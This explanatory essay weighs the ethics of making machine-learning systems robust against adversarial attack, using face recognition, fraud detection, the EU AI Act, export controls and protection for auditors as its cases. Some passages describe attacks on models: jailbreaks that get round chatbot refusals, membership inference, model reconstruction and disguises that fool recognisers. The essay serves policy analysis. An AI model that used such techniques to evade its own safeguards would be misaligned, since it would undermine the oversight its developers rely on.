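The best argument for making every system robust resembles the argument against back doors in encryption. Anyone who finds a weakness can use it, so a developer who leaves one for dissidents also leaves it for thieves. If a government uses face recognition to persecute people, the remedy is to ban that use, which also protects people who don't know how to fool a camera.

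The comparison with encryption is flawed, though, because strong encryption protects people whose messages a state wants to read, while a robust recogniser makes it harder for people to avoid being identified by a state's cameras. A ban is also least likely in the countries where people most need one.

Others think the answer depends on the system and the people it affects. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, wrote that robustness benefits society in most applications, such as malware detection and autonomous vehicles. They made an exception for face recognition, where being able to confuse the classifier may be useful. On this view, a developer should ask who is likely to alter the input and what happens to them if they fail, since a protester who fails may be jailed while a malware author only loses a victim.

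Choosing which systems to make robust is difficult when one technology can have both good and bad uses, like the face matchers and text filters described earlier. It is easier with specialised methods. The Feedzai team's training, for example, relied on what it costs a thief to change cards or fake a location, so it would be of little use to police using surveillance cameras.

Some researchers think this question can't be answered for a general method until somebody uses it. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) presents a procedure that turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a robust one. The user supplies the algorithm, labelled examples and a list of the alterations an attacker might make. The procedure adds every altered version of every example to the data. It then runs the algorithm repeatedly, giving more weight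 to the versions that earlier runs got wrong, and combines the resulting models' predictions by vote.

Montasser and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of runs that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of possible alterations per example. Going from a thousand alterations to a million at most quadruples the limit. The result is theoretical and assumes that a perfectly robust model exists, but the procedure would work the same way for a tumour detector and for a system that identifies dissidents. They wrote that the social consequences depend mainly on how people use the technology, and warned that the method could do harm where accuracy matters more than robustness.

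Yang and colleagues took a similar view of *DVERGE* (2020), a way to train several models with different weaknesses. In their tests, only 3 to 6 per cent of the attacks that fooled one model also fooled another. On its own, the method helps mainly against attackers who can't see inside the models, such as most card thieves and demonstrators.

Albert and colleagues replied in their 2021 survey that a method open to everyone can still help some people more than others. Adversarial training needs data and a lot of computing power, which banks and governments have but protesters don't. Funders also influence what researchers choose to work on. The US military agency DARPA helped fund both *DVERGE* and the work by Montasser and colleagues.

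Research that helps people evade surveillance can also be misused. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert and colleagues called for more tests of disguises on the groups that police watch most closely, such as Black people and sex workers. They accepted that better attacks would "work both ways", since others could use them against the same groups or to evade the police, but they thought that giving individuals more control outweighed the state's security concerns.

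The debate has since spread to chatbots. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods that stop a language model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. Developers try to make a model's refusals robust against "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round them. According to reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

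Ball and Hackemann don't want this research to stop. They define misuse as a use that violates internationally recognised human rights, or that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest it. Researchers can apply that definition to a product and its owner, but they can hardly apply it to a training method.

### Would withholding robustness protect dissidents?

Suppose a laboratory has a new method that would help both banks and police, and considers keeping it secret. A protester who is caught may go to prison, whereas a fraud victim loses money and may get it back from the bank. If secrecy kept ten protesters out of prison but led to 10,000 extra frauds of £300 each, or £3 million in all, many people would think secrecy was justified.

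But secrecy might not keep the protesters out of prison for long. In the tests by Petrelli and colleagues, newer software overcame most of the disguises within about a year. If the police keep their video and later buy better software, they may find the same ten people, and the victims will have lost their money for little benefit. The delay could still give someone time to leave the country.

The number of extra frauds is invented, and the real number could be much smaller, because most card thieves don't seem to disguise their payments carefully. So withholding a general method probably protects few dissidents and leaves few people exposed to fraud. The case for withholding a method is stronger when its main use is surveillance, as with software that identifies people with covered faces from a distance.

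A vendor can be more selective than a researcher, because it can refuse to harden an interior ministry's surveillance cameras without making bank customers easier to defraud.

### Vendors that vet their customers

In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert and colleagues proposed duties for vendors based on efforts to restrain the spyware industry. Vendors would check customers' human rights records and turn away governments with poor ones. They would refuse to harden a system against people such as protesters. They would also build in features that log uses and attacks, or that disable the product after detecting misuse.

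Vetting distinguishes a bank from a secret police force quite well, but it works less well for an ordinary police force, which may use the same software to look for both an identity thief and a demonstrator. Automatic checks rely on even less information about the user. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that a language model can't determine how someone will use its output, and that journalists, police and stalkers can all use the same techniques to profile a person from public sources.

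A customer can also split its purchases among vendors. If a ministry buys cameras from one company, a face matcher from another and a database from a third, each vendor may see no reason to refuse the sale. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) found that fragmented AI systems can contribute to authoritarian control, as centralised ones do, and that they escape oversight because they are fragmented.

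Two of the proposals have further problems. A log of attacks on a face recogniser is also a record of people who tried to hide from it, and a government could demand to see the log. Refusing to harden a product achieves little if the standard version can already recognise people in masks because airports wanted that feature.

These duties were still mostly voluntary in 2026. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Albert and colleagues wanted vendors to adopt, don't bind companies. An EU directive will require large companies to look for human rights abuses in their own operations and supply chains, but in early 2026 the EU limited it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and postponed the duties until 2029. The directive doesn't cover what customers do with a product.

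Vendors do sometimes refuse to serve a customer. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. The newspaper also reported that the unit had quickly moved its data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A vendor can therefore act after a sale, but journalists may find the abuse first, and the customer may switch to another supplier. Albert and colleagues had warned, based on experience with spyware, that voluntary measures rarely overcome organised abuse.

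### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, however robust the model is. It has applied since February 2025, and the amendments that delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems left Article 5's limits on biometric identification in force. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The table shows how Article 5 applies to some examples.

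| Use of face recognition | Under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| A bank compares a customer's face with that customer's stored photograph | not banned |
| Police scan a live crowd for demonstrators | banned |
| Police scan a live crowd for someone suspected only of fraud | banned |
| Police scan a live crowd for a murder suspect | possible, if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves |
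| Police search saved video for demonstrators | not banned |
| A company gathers faces indiscriminately from the web to build a database | banned |

The Act's limits on live face recognition come closer than any other remedy to keeping the benefits of robustness while limiting the harm. A bank can still make its face check as hard to fool as it likes. In a crowd, the Act protects both fraudsters and protesters from live recognition, so the protection doesn't depend on telling them apart. Fraud isn't on the Act's list of crimes serious enough to justify an exception.

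The biggest gap is saved video, where disguises also work worst. Another article of the Act requires searches of saved video to be linked to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and usually to be approved. But this article is among the high-risk duties that now start in December 2027. The Act also exempts national security, and it doesn't stop a European company from selling abroad a system that would be illegal to use at home.

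Hungary exposed this weakness in 2025, when it passed a law that let police use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Budapest Pride. Campaigners argued that this broke Article 5 of the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on whether the police system, which compares images that officers submit, works fast enough to count as "real-time". The march went ahead in June with a huge crowd, and the police later said they would not pursue those who took part, perhaps more because of the crowd's size than because of the Act.

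The ban on gathering faces from the web could protect people better than altering their photographs, because it doesn't depend on fooling every future model, but it is hard to enforce. Before the ban, data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands had fined the American company Clearview AI about €95 million in total for building a database of faces from the web. The privacy group noyb complained in 2025 that the company had largely ignored the authorities.

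### Export rules and trade restrictions

The EU has controlled exports of "cyber-surveillance items" more strictly since 2021. An exporter needs a licence for an item that isn't on the EU's control list once the authorities have said that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

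This test depends on the buyer's purpose, so in principle it can distinguish a foreign bank from a foreign secret police. But the rules cover only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people using data from information and telecommunication systems. In 2024 the European Commission advised that face recognition for analysing stored video could be covered, but exporters must check whether it was designed for covert use. A vendor can argue that cameras in plain view aren't covert. Export controls also generally exempt published research, so they don't stop a foreign government from using a robust training method it finds in a conference paper.

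The rules remained in force in 2026, but there is little evidence of their effect. The Commission publishes figures on licence applications and decisions. These can't show how many companies never applied because they expected a refusal, or whether refused buyers bought from China instead.

American restrictions focus on companies. In October 2019, the US Commerce Department put eight Chinese technology companies on its Entity List over repression in Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. Suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology. All three were apparently still on the list in 2026.

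The list applies to whole companies, so it affects tools for catching fraudsters along with tools for identifying protesters. Hikvision's cameras are used in shops as well as at demonstrations, and face recognition companies also sell identity checks. The list also restricts what a company can buy, but not which governments it can sell to. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring licences to export face recognition systems designed to scan crowds, but it doesn't seem to have completed the rule.

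Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. The restrictions may have slowed its growth, but they clearly didn't cripple the company. They had more effect on Sandvine, a Canadian company whose equipment inspects internet traffic. The United States listed it in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for censorship and to target activists. By October, Sandvine had left 32 countries and promised to leave 24 more, and the United States removed it from the list. Sandvine probably depended more on American suppliers and customers than Hikvision, which has a huge home market.

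### Protecting people who attack models to test them

Some people attack models to find out whether the operator is breaking the law. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* gives two examples. A "membership inference" attack tests whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data, which could help someone sue a face recognition company. And if a lender keeps its model secret, reconstructing the model from its answers may be one of the few ways to discover whether it relies on race. A developer who hardens a model against these attacks to prevent theft also makes such investigations harder.

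Courts can tell an auditor from a thief better than a model can. They can ask whether testers used their own accounts, avoided harming others and reported what they found. Legal protection for auditors doesn't help protesters who cover their faces, though, because they aren't testing the system.

In the United States, legal protection for researchers who test AI systems is patchy. A federal court ruled in 2020 that researchers don't commit a computer crime merely by breaking a website's terms of service to test for discrimination. In 2022, the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy defines that research in terms of security flaws, so it may not cover a test for racial bias, and it doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In October 2024, the government declined to exempt research into AI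 bias and trustworthiness from the ban on bypassing digital locks. The next set of exemptions isn't due until 2027.

The EU's AI Act gives outside researchers no general right to attack a high-risk system to test it. Some countries are acting separately. In December 2025, for example, Portugal exempted good-faith security researchers from punishment under certain conditions. Companies can also promise not to take legal action against researchers. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, published a standard promise for AI testing in January 2026, but companies don't have to adopt it.

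There is good evidence that outside testing can change products, though the best-known example didn't involve an attack. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii could tell whether a face was male or female. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test hadn't covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group.

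Auditors who test surveillance systems have a harder choice about whether to publish their results. If they report that a police facial recognition system fails on painted faces, protesters learn how to hide from it, but the vendor also learns what to fix.
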